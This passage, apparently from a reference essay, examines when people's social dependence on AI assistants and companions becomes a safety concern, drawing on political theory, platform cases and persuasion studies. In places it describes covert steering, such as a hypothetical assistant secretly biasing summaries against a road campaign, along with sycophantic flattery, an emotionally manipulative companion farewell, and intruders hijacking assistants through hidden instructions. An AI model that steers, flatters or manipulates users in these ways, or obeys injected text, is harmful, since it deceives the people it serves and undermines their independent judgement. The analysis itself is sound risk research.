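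Russia pressured people to switch messaging apps. In August 2025, its communications regulator restricted voice calls on WhatsApp and Telegram, which it said fraudsters and saboteurs were using. From September, sellers had to install Max, a messenger from the Russian company VK, on new phones. A state can overcome people's reluctance to be the first to switch by making the old channel worse and preinstalling the new one. But these measures pushed people towards a service that critics fear the authorities can monitor, and those who refuse to use it may find it harder to reach relatives who have switched.

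In October 2025 Meta made a commercial decision to change WhatsApp's terms for businesses, excluding general-purpose AI assistants from 15 January 2026 while keeping its own assistant in the app. It said the business service was meant for companies to contact their customers and that the chatbots strained its systems. OpenAI and Microsoft announced that they would withdraw their assistants from WhatsApp. ChatGPT users could link their WhatsApp conversations to an OpenAI account, but users of Microsoft's Copilot could not transfer theirs.

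The change didn't cut anyone off from friends, since WhatsApp continued to deliver messages. But it shows that the operator of a main channel can also decide which assistants people use there. If the association had run its assistant inside WhatsApp, Meta could have forced the assistant out even if its operator wanted to stay. Users had about three months' warning and little influence over the change, but competition authorities had more influence. In December 2025 the European Commission opened an investigation, and Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the terms while it completed its own investigation.

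### How much the motive matters

These decisions had different motives, and some had more than one. Meta had an obvious commercial interest in keeping rivals out. OpenAI said that retiring old models let it concentrate on the ones most people used. Concern for children motivated the Replika change, and China's rules aimed to protect both users and national security. Nepal said its ban enforced a registration rule, but its critics saw an attempt to silence them. Russia cited fraud, although its restrictions also favoured a messenger it could supervise more easily.

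A change made for a good reason could still be abrupt. Replika removed the feature overnight for the sake of child safety, while Meta gave its competitors' customers three months' notice. By the domination argument, all of these people were subject to someone else's power before anything changed, whatever the motive.

The motive affects the remedy more. When a company acts for profit, customers can threaten to leave and a competition authority can intervene. When it removes a feature for safety, restoring the feature for everyone may also restore the danger, so users have a stronger claim to notice and support than to getting it back. Attachment to GPT-4o matters for correcting flawed models for the same reason. When a company says it is following the law, people need to know which parts of the change the law requires, as the arguments about Doubao showed. Political control is the hardest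 to contest because the decision was made by the government, which people would normally ask for help. Nepal lifted its ban within days, but only after people had died.

### What reports of these cases cannot show

Dramatic losses attract more attention than uneventful changes. OpenAI retired several other models along with GPT-4o, and few people organised to save them. The protesters were a small and vocal group. The posts Lai studied came from 381 accounts, and those Wu studied came from 6,270, which posted almost ten times each on average. Someone who quietly moved to a rival had little reason to use the hashtag, so the posts can't be used to estimate how many users left. On RedNote, 31 of the 120 posts that Yuan and colleagues first selected had disappeared before they could collect the discussions. Posts written after the closures were the most likely to be missing, and they would have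 been the most useful for learning how people adjusted.

Users' accounts also aren't enough to establish what changed in the product. Many people called GPT-4o's successors cold, but *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), apparently the first published study to test that claim, concluded that the models' empathy had not changed. If so, the new models may have seemed colder because people were already upset about the switch, or because something else about the replies was different.

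None of these studies could compare users who lost a companion with similar people who kept theirs, which is the most important gap in the evidence. Nor did any follow individual users long enough to learn whether someone who was miserable a month after the loss later started calling an old friend or became more isolated. An operator that had already decided to retire a model could provide the missing comparison by choosing at random, with users' consent, who loses access first and who keeps it for another two months. It could then ask both groups about their mood, their sleep and the people they had seen.

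## What a society loses when association runs through a few systems

If people organise everything through one system, they may stop keeping up the halls, clubs and habits that would let them organise without it. Users notice at once when an operator closes an AI companion or a channel, but a neighbourhood or a country can lose these alternatives more slowly, while every service keeps running and most users are content. Three arguments from before chatbots explain why that might matter, though each predicts a different loss.

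### Tocqueville: people forget how to combine

Alexis de Tocqueville, a French aristocrat, wrote *Democracy in America* (1835–1840) after touring the United States in 1831 and 1832. He thought a great landowner in an aristocracy could build a bridge or defy a king without persuading anyone, because hundreds of people had to obey him. Where citizens are equal, he thought, each is free but weak, and achieves little unless others choose to help. They learn to work together by doing it, often over small matters such as a road or a school. If they stop, the government has to do more for them, so they get less practice and need the government more. Tocqueville feared that this might end in a mild government that looked after people's comforts and kept them in permanent childhood.

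His premises are that individuals can't resist a central power alone but can resist it together, and that the ability to act together fades without practice. If he is right, the assistant will make the association busier and its members less capable. Members would notice the loss only when the group needed something the assistant couldn't or wouldn't do, such as organize a boycott of its operator.

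Tocqueville valued newspapers as intermediaries because people scattered across a large country needed a way to find each other. But readers still had to hire a meeting room and keep their association's accounts themselves, and an AI assistant can do much of that work for them.

### Arendt: isolated people cannot resist

Hannah Arendt, a political thinker who fled Nazi Germany, distinguished isolation from loneliness in later editions of *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951). Isolated people can't act politically because nobody will act with them, though they may still have a family and a trade. Lonely people feel that everyone has abandoned them. In her view, power comes from people acting together, so every tyrant tries to isolate his subjects. Totalitarian rule also reaches into private life and draws on loneliness. People with nobody to compare impressions with lose confidence in their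 own experience and become drawn to an ideology that explains everything from one premise.

Arendt's account of isolation predicts that people who meet mainly through a few systems are easier to isolate, because whoever controls the systems can separate them without arresting anyone. It also predicts trouble for someone whose main confidant is an AI companion that nearly always agrees, since such a companion doesn't offer an independent view of the world. So far, that probably describes few people, because most young users still take their problems to other people first. Arendt described isolation as fertile ground for total rule, which is a weaker claim than that isolation produces it.

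Weimar Germany is a hard case for both writers. *Bowling for Fascism* (Satyanath, Voigtländer and Voth, 2017) found that the Nazi Party recruited members faster in towns with denser networks of clubs, apparently because people met Nazis through groups such as choirs and bowling clubs. The link was weaker in Prussia, where the regional government was more stable. Clubs can therefore help a movement that wants to abolish them, and how well they check power depends on the institutions around them. Once in power, the Nazis dissolved or took over most independent associations, which suggests that they still saw such groups as a threat.

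### Illich: a tool removes its alternatives

The social critic Ivan Illich introduced the term "radical monopoly" in *Tools for Conviviality* (1973). Under an ordinary monopoly, people who want a soft drink may have to buy one brand, but they can still drink water. In a radical monopoly, one kind of product makes it hard to meet a need in any other way. Cars were his main example. Once most people drive, shops and jobs move further apart and wide roads cut across walking routes. Walking then becomes impractical even for people who never wanted a car, and a wider choice of cars doesn't help them.

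Illich assumed that a tool changes everyone's surroundings as well as serving its user, and that older ways of doing things depend on the old surroundings. For AI-mediated ties, he would predict that competition between operators does not solve the main problem, just as it did not for the mother whose school, football club and building all organise through apps. People who refuse to use an assistant would suffer first, perhaps because nobody pins notices to the board any more.

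### How the alternatives decay

People who never chose a system can lose their alternative to it. Suppose the association rents a room for £600 a year and splits the rent equally among the members who use it. Its 40 members value the room at £16, £17 and so on, up to £55 a year. If they all share the rent, each pays £15, which is less than the room is worth to any of them.

Now the assistant makes the room less useful, because members can settle most things on their phones. If everyone's valuation falls by £5, the least keen members drop out, the rent for the others rises, and a few more leave. The process stops with 32 members paying £18.75 each. If everyone's valuation falls by £10, it doesn't stop:

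| Members sharing the rent | Rent each | Members who then leave |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | £15.00 | 9 |
| 31 | £19.35 | 5 |
| 26 | £23.08 | 4 |
| 22 | £27.27 | 4 |
| 18 | £33.33 | 6 |
| 12 | £50.00 | 12 |

The room closes even though the 40 members together still value it at £1,020 a year, well above the rent. The keenest member would have paid three times the original share and may never have used the assistant. The group could have saved the room by charging keen members more, but only if somebody had noticed in time.

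Rival groups can disappear in a similar way. A second association in the next street gives dissatisfied members somewhere to go, but it needs enough people to fill a committee. If the assistant steers newcomers towards the larger group, the smaller one may fold. Leaving the larger group then becomes harder, even for members who were happy to do without the assistant.

The Google paper *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) describes similar losses in things that people maintain without meaning to. People add to shared knowledge as a by-product of learning, and groups keep their memories alive by talking about them. If everyone asks a chatbot instead, both may weaken. After a public disaster, people who take their distress to a private assistant may also share less of the grief and anger that can lead to joint action. Most of these collective effects are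 still conjecture, and Denton and colleagues largely describe them as risks.

Older technologies provide better evidence. In *Broadband Internet and Social Capital* (2022), Geraci, Nardotto and colleagues used the fact that British connections slow with distance from the local network equipment, and found that fast internet reduced civic and political engagement. In *Do Television and Radio Destroy Social Capital?* (2009), Benjamin Olken compared Indonesian villages whose reception differed because of mountains. Villages with better reception had less participation in social activities and less trust, but reception had no detectable effect on discussion at village meetings or on corruption in a road project. These studies provide some causal evidence that a convenient medium draws people away from groups. Olken found no sign that weaker groups leave officials unchecked, which is the next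 step in Tocqueville's argument.

### Online communities after chatbots

Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, looks like a dramatic case of decay. According to PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026), users asked 207,204 questions in March 2014, its busiest month. The yearly total fell from 1,336,266 in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, to 788,512 in 2023, 398,648 in 2024 and 108,981 in 2025. Users asked only 12,322 questions in the first seven months of 2026, though the monthly count rose slightly from 1,076 in June to 1,442 in July.

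Chatbots are probably not the only cause. Techzine also blames hostile moderators, and PPC Land mentions research in which 49% of 968 posts by new users met obstacles such as closure, silence or unexplained negative votes. But people complained about such treatment long before ChatGPT, and the site still received over 1.3 million questions in 2022, so hostility alone can't explain the later collapse.

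The kinds of questions that disappeared also suggest that chatbots contributed to the decline. In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to sort a sample of 54,600 questions, mainly about the programming language Python, by difficulty. Basic questions fell from about a third to under 7% three years after ChatGPT's release, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 54%. The fall in easier questions was concentrated in topics with plenty of existing material that chatbots could have learned from. Han and colleagues conclude that harder knowledge persists, but advanced questions made up a larger share of a shrinking total. If the same shares held across the whole site, the number of advanced questions fell from about 200,000 in 2022 to under 60,000 in 2025.

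Reddit, a collection of discussion forums, shows no such collapse. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) compared 26 communities that give factual advice, for example on law or money, with 90 hobby communities. From the six months before June 2022 to the same months a year later, posts in the advice communities rose 5.1% relative to the hobby ones. The study rules out a fall of more than 3.4%.

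Ibrahim and Zaki also ran the comparison at 66 earlier dates, when ChatGPT can't have had any effect. The comparison still produced differences as large as those other researchers had attributed to chatbots. For example, posts in communities for idle curiosity fell by 18.3% after ChatGPT's release, but they had been falling at about that rate for years.

The result for advice communities seems to have lasted. They had 24% more posts in 2024 and 2025 than in 2021 and 2022, again relative to hobby communities, although changes to Google's search may have sent them more visitors. AI-written posts could be hiding a decline in human ones, but the team's best estimates suggest that there were too few AI-written posts to hide even the smallest decline previously reported for Reddit.

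Communities where people want a human response, such as grief forums, are the most relevant to social ties. Posts there fell by an estimated 1.8% relative to hobby communities (95% confidence interval about −8% to +5%). This doesn't suggest that people had started taking their grief to chatbots instead, but the comparison ended in May 2023, when far fewer people used chatbots.

### Lost traffic and lost ties

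A question-and-answer site can receive fewer questions without its users losing social ties. Someone who asks a stranger how to sort a list, gets an answer and never returns has not formed a tie, so none is lost if that person asks a chatbot instead. *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) cites research finding that the decline was concentrated among newer users with few connections on the site, while experienced contributors stayed active.

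Other evidence suggests that experts are leaving too. Amir (2026), in *Research shows experts and contributors leaving online communities amidst silent 'knowledge reset'*, reports research that attributes their departure to AI. But some experts left before chatbots arrived. *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (2026) studied a sister site of Stack Overflow for Ethereum blockchain developers. The share of accepted answers that came from its highest-rated users fell from 53.5% in 2020 to 10.9% in 2022. Questions then fell from 8,316 in 2022 to 873 in 2025, and the typical wait for a first answer grew from about three hours to almost thirteen. A cryptocurrency slump at the start of that period may explain part of the drop in questions, since an earlier slump had cut them by 64%.

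Stack Overflow's regular users did have ties to lose. In 2023, moderators across its network went on strike over the company's policy on AI-generated content, and strangers would have found that hard to organise. If those regulars still talk to each other, the main loss may be the newcomers who would have joined them. A group of 100 regulars that loses 10% a year and recruits nobody has about 35 left after ten years, even if no friendship ends because of a chatbot. We don't know how far this has happened, because a count of questions doesn't show who still knows whom. Ibrahim and Zaki chose not to track individual accounts because their sample included forums for abuse survivors and people in crisis.

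Stack Overflow's senior vice-president for community, quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), rejects the idea that the company is dying and says that such predictions mistake a change in how people reach knowledge for the disappearance of the knowledge. That is a fair point about the archive, but a programmer who gets an old answer through a chatbot has no chance to thank the person who wrote it or to answer somebody else's question. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Are LLMs making StackOverflow irrelevant?* suggests that many former users now ask AI systems inside their own companies, so other programmers don't see their questions either.

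### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend the worry about lost participation to the economy, culture and the state. They argue that these systems serve people because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting or boycotting a company, and because the systems can't run without people's work. A government that needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks has a reason to educate them and not to provoke them too much, and any of them might refuse an order. If AI did this work better and more cheaply, the government would have less reason to care what people wanted, even if elections continued.

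The paper compares this to states that live on oil revenue and need less from their citizens. It also argues that the systems influence each other, so a loss in one could speed up losses in the rest. People might eventually be unable to influence their future or even secure what they need to live. This could happen without any AI system seizing power or disobeying anyone.

Kulveit and colleagues think harmful cultural practices have had a natural limit, because a practice that ruined the communities that followed it tended to disappear with them. That limit would weaken if AI systems could create and spread culture without human help. They expect people to welcome AI into social life because patience and affection are scarce and AI can supply plenty of both. As more people welcome it, refusing becomes harder. Eventually, people might be able to reach some parts of culture only through an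 AI system, much as they need lawyers to deal with the courts. That would be a radical monopoly in Illich's sense.

The same reasoning might apply to a neighbourhood association. Its chair has to listen to members because she needs eight of them to run the summer fair, and any of them can refuse. If an assistant and a hired crew do the work, she needs only the members' subscriptions. The others may stop inviting an awkward man they put up with because he could fix the loudspeakers. He may also lose his best chance of making friends, since people often become friends by doing a job together.

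This application is conjecture, and there is good reason to doubt part of it. A government might collect taxes without workers, and a factory might run without them, but groups that exist for company, such as choirs, will always need members. AI companions could still take up time that members would otherwise spend with these groups, and trials of chatbots have not settled whether they do.

### Objections to the disempowerment argument

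The state, the market and public opinion could correct each other, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that their influence on each other can also spread harm, as when tobacco companies used their money to shape both laws and attitudes. Using one system to fix another may only move the problem. If a government taxed AI profits and used the money to support everyone, people would depend on the government, which would no longer depend on them. Rules to protect culture from AI would also give the state more power over how people talk to each other.

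This reply shows that checks can fail, but not that they will all fail together. Doctors, courts and campaigners eventually restrained the tobacco industry in many countries. Kulveit and colleagues would presumably answer that those people could do so because society still needed them.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this paper and a similar account by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh for assuming that AI keeps improving without interruption while people gradually lose power. A ten-year interruption would give voters, courts and clubs time to adapt. But these scenarios depend mainly on AI eventually surpassing people at most of this work, so an interruption would only delay the outcome unless people used the time well.

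The comparison with oil states is also open to dispute. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Haber and Menaldo followed countries over many decades and found that relying on oil and minerals did not generally make them less democratic. Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the harm appeared only after the 1970s, when governments took control of oil revenue from foreign companies. Norway was a settled democracy before it found oil and has remained one. So a government that needs its citizens less may be most dangerous where they don't already have working institutions. That would make Tocqueville's worry more pressing, because people would have to maintain those institutions before they needed them.

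### What the same systems make possible

Arguments about lost clubs and halls can make the past sound more welcoming than it was. Someone whose situation is shared by one person in 10,000 would expect to find only one or two others in a town of 20,000, and might be afraid to ask. A platform can introduce hundreds of such people to each other, which no village hall did.

*Surfacing and Applying Meaning* (Chen, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes how LGBTQ+ people in Taiwan use online communities to find words for experiences that family expectations can make hard to discuss. They still face hostility online, but may face less of it than offline. In surveys of gay and bisexual young men cited in the paper, 60.3% reported harassment offline and 34.4% online.

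Chen and colleagues interviewed ten people, designed a chatbot with eight, and had 11 try it. The chatbot looked up relevant material and helped users understand hostile posts and decide how to respond. Participants wanted it to work with them rather than speak for them. They found it useful, but a few sessions can't show whether it strengthened their friendships. Such a chatbot relies on people continuing to write about their lives, so it would gradually become outdated if people confided only in chatbots.

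Assistants could also help people talk to each other directly. Xiao and Calvo (2026), in *AI as Relational Translator*, propose such an assistant for first-generation East Asian migrants in Western countries. If a user said "I'm fine", the assistant would check whether something was wrong. It would also suggest culturally suitable ways of raising a problem with other people. In a family quarrel, it would explain the disagreement in terms of both independence and obligation. Xiao and Calvo recognise that the assistant could misread people who are being indirect on purpose, or spell out what they preferred to leave unsaid.

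Xiao and Calvo would measure the assistant's success by how much less its users needed it and how much more time they spent with other people. It would teach general principles instead of supplying answers, and help less as users gained confidence. This would answer Tocqueville's concern, since people would get more practice at associating rather than less. But Xiao and Calvo have not yet tested the idea. A company that charged a monthly fee would also lose a customer each time the assistant succeeded, so a library or a migrants' association might have more reason to run one.

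## When dependence becomes a safety concern, and what would reduce it

Few operators are likely to build an assistant that teaches its users to manage without it, so many people will probably keep depending on AI systems for part of their social lives. Dependence alone doesn't make a system unsafe, since people also depend on dentists and bus drivers, usually without danger.

### Consumer harm, political wrong and safety concern

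Dependence becomes a safety concern when there is a realistic prospect of serious, widespread or hard-to-reverse harm from misuse of the system or a fault in the model. For example, an operator serving 100,000 tenants' associations might stop introducing tenants who share a landlord just before a rent dispute. If the operator only doubled its price, members would have an ordinary consumer complaint. They would have a political complaint, of the kind made in republican political theory, if the operator could delete their association's list whenever it liked, even if it kept the price low and never deleted anything.

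One system can cause all three complaints, but fixing one doesn't fix the others. A user-owned co-operative could give every member a vote and still run a model that encourages suicidal users to harm themselves. A single death would make that a safety concern, because the same model would be talking to everyone else. The complaints also need different evidence. Members can see a price rise on their bill and an operator's power in its contract, but a safety concern needs a plausible account of how the harm would happen.

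### How official bodies and developers treat it

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, lists emotional dependence among the risks to human autonomy, alongside declining skills and excessive trust in automated answers. It covers manipulation separately. It cites OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment. That would be roughly a million people, since other figures in the report imply about 700 million weekly users. The report describes the evidence on AI companions as mixed and calls the possible effects of lost autonomy on society "highly speculative".

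The *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), from a panel set up by the UN General Assembly, says that AI companions offer real benefits but create "significant risks of dependency, manipulation and harm in crisis situations". It also warns that the concentration of computing power and data in a few firms and countries creates a risk of authoritarianism. But the panel accepts that nobody understands well how individual conversations add up to effects on civic life, because most studies measure a single point in time rather than change over time.

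Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel, and the panel cites the safety report, so agreement between the panel and the report is weaker evidence than it seems. The panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026).

AI developers mostly deal with emotional reliance through rules for how their models should behave. In October 2025, OpenAI announced in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* that it would test for emotional reliance before releasing new models. Its Model Spec says its models should respect users' ties to other people. Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Claude can give emotional support but should also care whether the user has other support. Reliance is acceptable if the user would endorse it on reflection. These are sensible aims, but each company writes its own rules and judges its own compliance,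 and it can change the rules or how it judges compliance.

Developers disagree about whether persuasion belongs among the most severe risks. OpenAI removed it from the list tracked by its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, leaving other policies to cover it. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. Both frameworks mainly address what a model can do rather than how much people depend on it.

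### Six conditions

The following list is this reference's own synthesis of the arguments and evidence about when dependence becomes dangerous:

1. The system is people's main channel to one another.
2. Groups cannot readily leave it.
3. Nobody effectively checks the operator's discretion.
4. The system can steer people effectively, in ways that are hard to detect.
5. Many people depend on the same model.
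6. People have become less able to organise against it.

Dependence is the source of the danger only when an assistant is both its users' main channel to one another and hard to leave. If the association's assistant wrongly announced that a meeting was off, neighbours with each other's phone numbers would soon find out. If they could also switch assistants easily, the harm would mostly end once they noticed it. For a companion, the equivalent of being the main channel is being someone's main confidant. A chatbot that anyone could drop might still mislead millions of voters the night before an election, but that danger would come from misplaced trust, which needs other remedies.

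Of the ways dependence can lead to harm, only deliberate misuse by the operator requires that the operator's decisions go unchecked. An outside body that saw every change to the rules and could reverse it would prevent much of that misuse, but it might miss an intruder or a fault that nobody understood.

The other three conditions make the harm worse. An operator or government can do harm without steering by cutting people off, as Nepal's government did, but people notice a closure within minutes. If an assistant introduces critics to each other a little less often, the critics have nothing to notice, and so no reason to leave even if leaving is easy.

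When everyone relies on one model, a fault is more likely to hurt them all at once. Suppose every model has a 2% chance of developing a serious fault in a given year. On average, 2% of users will encounter one, whether they all use the same model or divide equally among ten. But the chance that more than half of users are affected in the same year is 2% with one model and about one in 80 million with ten that fail independently. The real chance with ten would be much higher, because separately developed models seem to process information in similar ways and, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, may share weaknesses.

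Harm lasts longer when people lose the ability to organise. A group that still has a hall, a phone list and someone who can run a meeting can respond to a bad operator within days. Losing this ability is also the least documented condition, since the best evidence that convenient media weaken groups comes from studies of broadband and television.

### How well assistants persuade

Experiments have tested steering through conversation more thoroughly than any other part of the argument. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders across 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In three of the four experiments, the persuaders argued for positions on UK policy, and participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated. The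 researchers didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a person.

The AI systems changed people's opinions more than any group of people did. Fifty-six elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinion by 8.3 points more than the control conversation, and AI moved it 4.6 points more than they did. The debaters had chosen the issues themselves and spent about eight paid hours preparing. Forty-three of them then spent another eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place, but they still moved opinion 4.1 points less than the AI did.

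AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it supplies. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it was only as persuasive as the coached debaters. Across the groups, the number of checkable claims in a conversation closely predicted how much people's views changed. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and people were hardly more likely to think their partner had made things up when more of the claims were false.

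In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with the control conversation, and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that conversations with AI also raised the share of people who signed real petitions by over ten percentage points. The effects on people's actions were unrelated to the effects on their opinions, so an opinion survey would be a poor way to detect this kind of influence.

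The effects on opinion mostly faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, and 2,782 rated their views again. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. The researchers also detected no effect on a new decision about donating. They had not preregistered this follow-up, but it is the best available evidence on how long such persuasion lasts.

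An operator can use this ability without writing any arguments. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that if both sides of a dispute use the same models, power could shift to the companies that decide which positions those models will argue for. The UN panel cites research in which further training made a model up to 51% more persuasive and changes to its instructions added another 27%. Users normally don't see the training or the instructions.

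### Whether attachment makes people easier to persuade

All these persuaders were strangers to the people they talked to, and a companion that someone has talked to for a year might be more convincing. The few experiments that come close to testing this have had mixed results.

*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) varied whether an assistant was warm and whether it used personal context. More than half of participants lost confidence in experts after talking to an assistant with both features, but so did more than half of those whose assistant had neither. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports that research also conflicts on whether tailoring messages makes them more persuasive, and that supplying many facts persuades more reliably.

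Some evidence suggests that a bond with a chatbot affects how much it can change people's minds. Sen and Lee (2026), in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, had 120 people make small talk with a chatbot called Drew, which also told them something false about health or nutrition. Either Drew, a separate expert chatbot or a web page then corrected the mistake. People who liked Drew more and had told it more about themselves changed their minds further, but only if Drew made the correction. If they were simply easier to persuade, the same pattern should have appeared with the other two sources. However, each group had only 40 people, and the relationship lasted about 15 minutes.

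*When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) tested the effect of rapport with a fellow listener. Participants and an AI character heard arguments about eating habits together. When the character changed its mind, participants who had first done an ice-breaker with it changed theirs more than those who had skipped the ice-breaker. When it held out after the ice-breaker, participants changed their minds less. A companion might therefore influence someone by appearing to be persuaded itself, without making any argument.

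Attachment may matter more because it gives an assistant more opportunities to persuade. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes a three-week experiment with 1,364 people, some of whom discussed personal problems with a flattering model. Their preference for advice from friends and family over advice from AI was 0.37 points weaker, on a seven-point scale, than that of people who used a neutral model. The effect was small, and feeling understood seemed to account for over half of it. Kirk and colleagues similarly worry that warm models could create a cycle in which use increases demand for more use.

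If the effect of one conversation mostly fades, a companion that someone talks to every night could keep renewing it. Nobody has shown that this happens. Researchers could test it directly by giving people a warm or a cold model for a month and then having each model argue for the same policy.

### Misuse by an operator or a state

Suppose a government wants to weaken a campaign against a new road, so it pressures the operator of the AI assistant that local associations use. The operator changes the assistant's instructions. The assistant then stops suggesting meetings about the road, makes campaigners' messages sound more hostile when it summarises them, and answers questions with facts from only one side. Members don't notice the change because the assistant seems as helpful as usual. The campaign shrinks, and its organisers conclude that their neighbours have lost interest.

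This example is hypothetical, but operators can already do each part of it. A state may also influence models without contacting their operators. The UN panel cites a study of 37 countries in which language models rated countries with tighter media control more favourably, perhaps because of the models' training text.

People can refuse to carry out a harmful order, and in principle a model could too. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should not help anyone seize power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. Such a refusal may stop a rogue employee or a customer, but it protects less against the company itself, which could train a more obedient model.

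### Capture by an intruder

An intruder who takes over an assistant can do much of what its operator can do, even if the operator is honest and well supervised. The intruder might steal an employee's password or hide instructions in a message, since an assistant may mistake text from outsiders for a command. The UN panel cites success rates of up to 84% for attacks on widely used coding agents. Assistants that arrange meetings may be easier or harder to attack, but they also have to read messages from almost anyone.

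An intruder with access to the association's assistant would learn which neighbours no longer speak to each other and could write to both of them in the chair's name. Outside auditors might not notice for weeks. Limiting what the assistant can do alone would help more than outside audits, for example by requiring the chair to approve anything it sends to the whole group.

### A flawed model that is hard to withdraw

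A flaw in an AI assistant is easiest to fix before users get used to it. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT noticeably more flattering and began withdrawing it within days. If it had waited a year, more people would have used the flattering version and become attached to it. Once users are attached, keeping a flawed model can harm some of them while removing it can hurt others, as the protests over GPT-4o showed.

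The warmth that makes people fond of a model may also make it less reliable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which models tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make mistakes such as agreeing with false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice. The warm models did about as well as more reliable models on standard tests, so an operator might not discover the problem until many people were using them.

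An operator in this position could phase the model out rather than keep it for everyone or remove it overnight. Closing it to new users at once would stop the number of attached people from growing, and the operator could then help existing users move off it. But if the model was encouraging suicide, even a month-long phase-out would be too long.

### The conditions in four cases

| Condition | The association | A lone companion user | A state-run messenger | An open protocol |
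|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main channel | Yes | Perhaps her main confidant | For many people | Perhaps |
| Hard to leave | A little | If she is attached | Yes | Not for one provider |
| Unchecked operator | Mostly | Mostly | Yes | No single operator |
| Hidden steering | Possible | Possible | Possible | Depends on users' software |
| Many on one model | If the operator is large | Usually | If it adds an assistant | Depends on users' software |
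| Weaker organising | Slightly | If she is isolated | If people fear surveillance | Little |

The association on its own is hardly a safety concern, because its members could rebuild the list in a few weekends. But its operator serves four million people in 100,000 groups and could take just an afternoon to change how all of them meet. Regulators should therefore assess the operator as a whole, since a harm that seems mild in each group could be serious across all of them.

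People who use a companion alone have more to lose and fewer people to notice a change. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) reports that about half of Replika's users have romantic relationships with their companions. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), one woman had decided to delete her companion after an exam because she no longer needed its support, but she said its farewell conversation "made me second-guess everything". Moving to another service may not appeal to such users. Those in *Large Language Lovers* (2026) were sharply divided over whether a companion could move at all, and they ranked the company among the strongest influences on the relationship, after themselves and the companion.

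The safety concern is that the model behind her AI companion is probably talking to many others like her, so a fault or a deliberate change could affect them all. Controlling the companion gives the operator little power over her social ties, because she doesn't use it to reach other people.

A state-run messenger can be dangerous without any AI. The government can read messages, remove groups and punish organisers, and users can't rely on a regulator to restrain it if the regulator answers to the same government. An AI assistant would also let the state sort through what people write with little effort. The danger is smaller where people still use other channels, although people who fear surveillance may be unwilling to organise on those either.

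An open protocol removes the single operator, but most users could still choose the same assistant to read and answer their messages. If thirty of the forty neighbours used one company's assistant to summarise their email, that company could influence what they thought of each other without owning the email service.

### Reasons for doubt

Sceptics can point out that most measured effects are small. The most impressive persuasion results had shrunk to 1.9 points after several months. Participants in that research were paid, and their conversations had a median length of 14 minutes. Few campaigns could get a large share of voters to have such conversations.

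Trials of companions are also somewhat reassuring. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games daily for 21 days. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), which appears to describe the same trial, found no significant relationship between how human the chatbot seemed to participants and their social health scores. These results count against the idea that companions are addictive for everyone. However, the trial was too small to provide much evidence about rare, serious harm, and people who agree to use a companion for a study may differ from those who seek one out.

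People have raised similar alarms before. In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020), the psychologist Amy Orben describes research from 1941 in which over half the children studied were declared severely addicted to crime dramas on film and radio. In *Moral Panic Beats First Amendment In Sixth Circuit’s Ohio Social Media Ruling* (2026), a post on the website Techdirt, Mike Masnick says an American appeals court fell for a moral panic when it sided with Ohio over a law restricting minors' use of social media.

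This history is a good reason to distrust dramatic claims about typical users. It is less relevant to a fault or deliberate misuse that affects many people at once, which could happen even if the typical user were well. Some of the old worries also had a basis, as Olken's study of television and radio in Indonesia showed.

Competition is a better reason for doubt, because several companies offer capable assistants and one person can switch without persuading their friends to switch too. An operator caught steering its users could lose many of them quickly. But users have to discover the steering first, and a rival model may have the same fault. Competition also helps less when the assistant is part of a group's main messaging channel, because the operator can exclude rivals, as Meta tried to do on WhatsApp.

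Together, these objections make it unlikely that most people who use assistants today face this kind of danger. The objections are weaker for people who have no one else to confide in, and in places where one company or government controls both the channel and the assistant.

### Interoperability and portability

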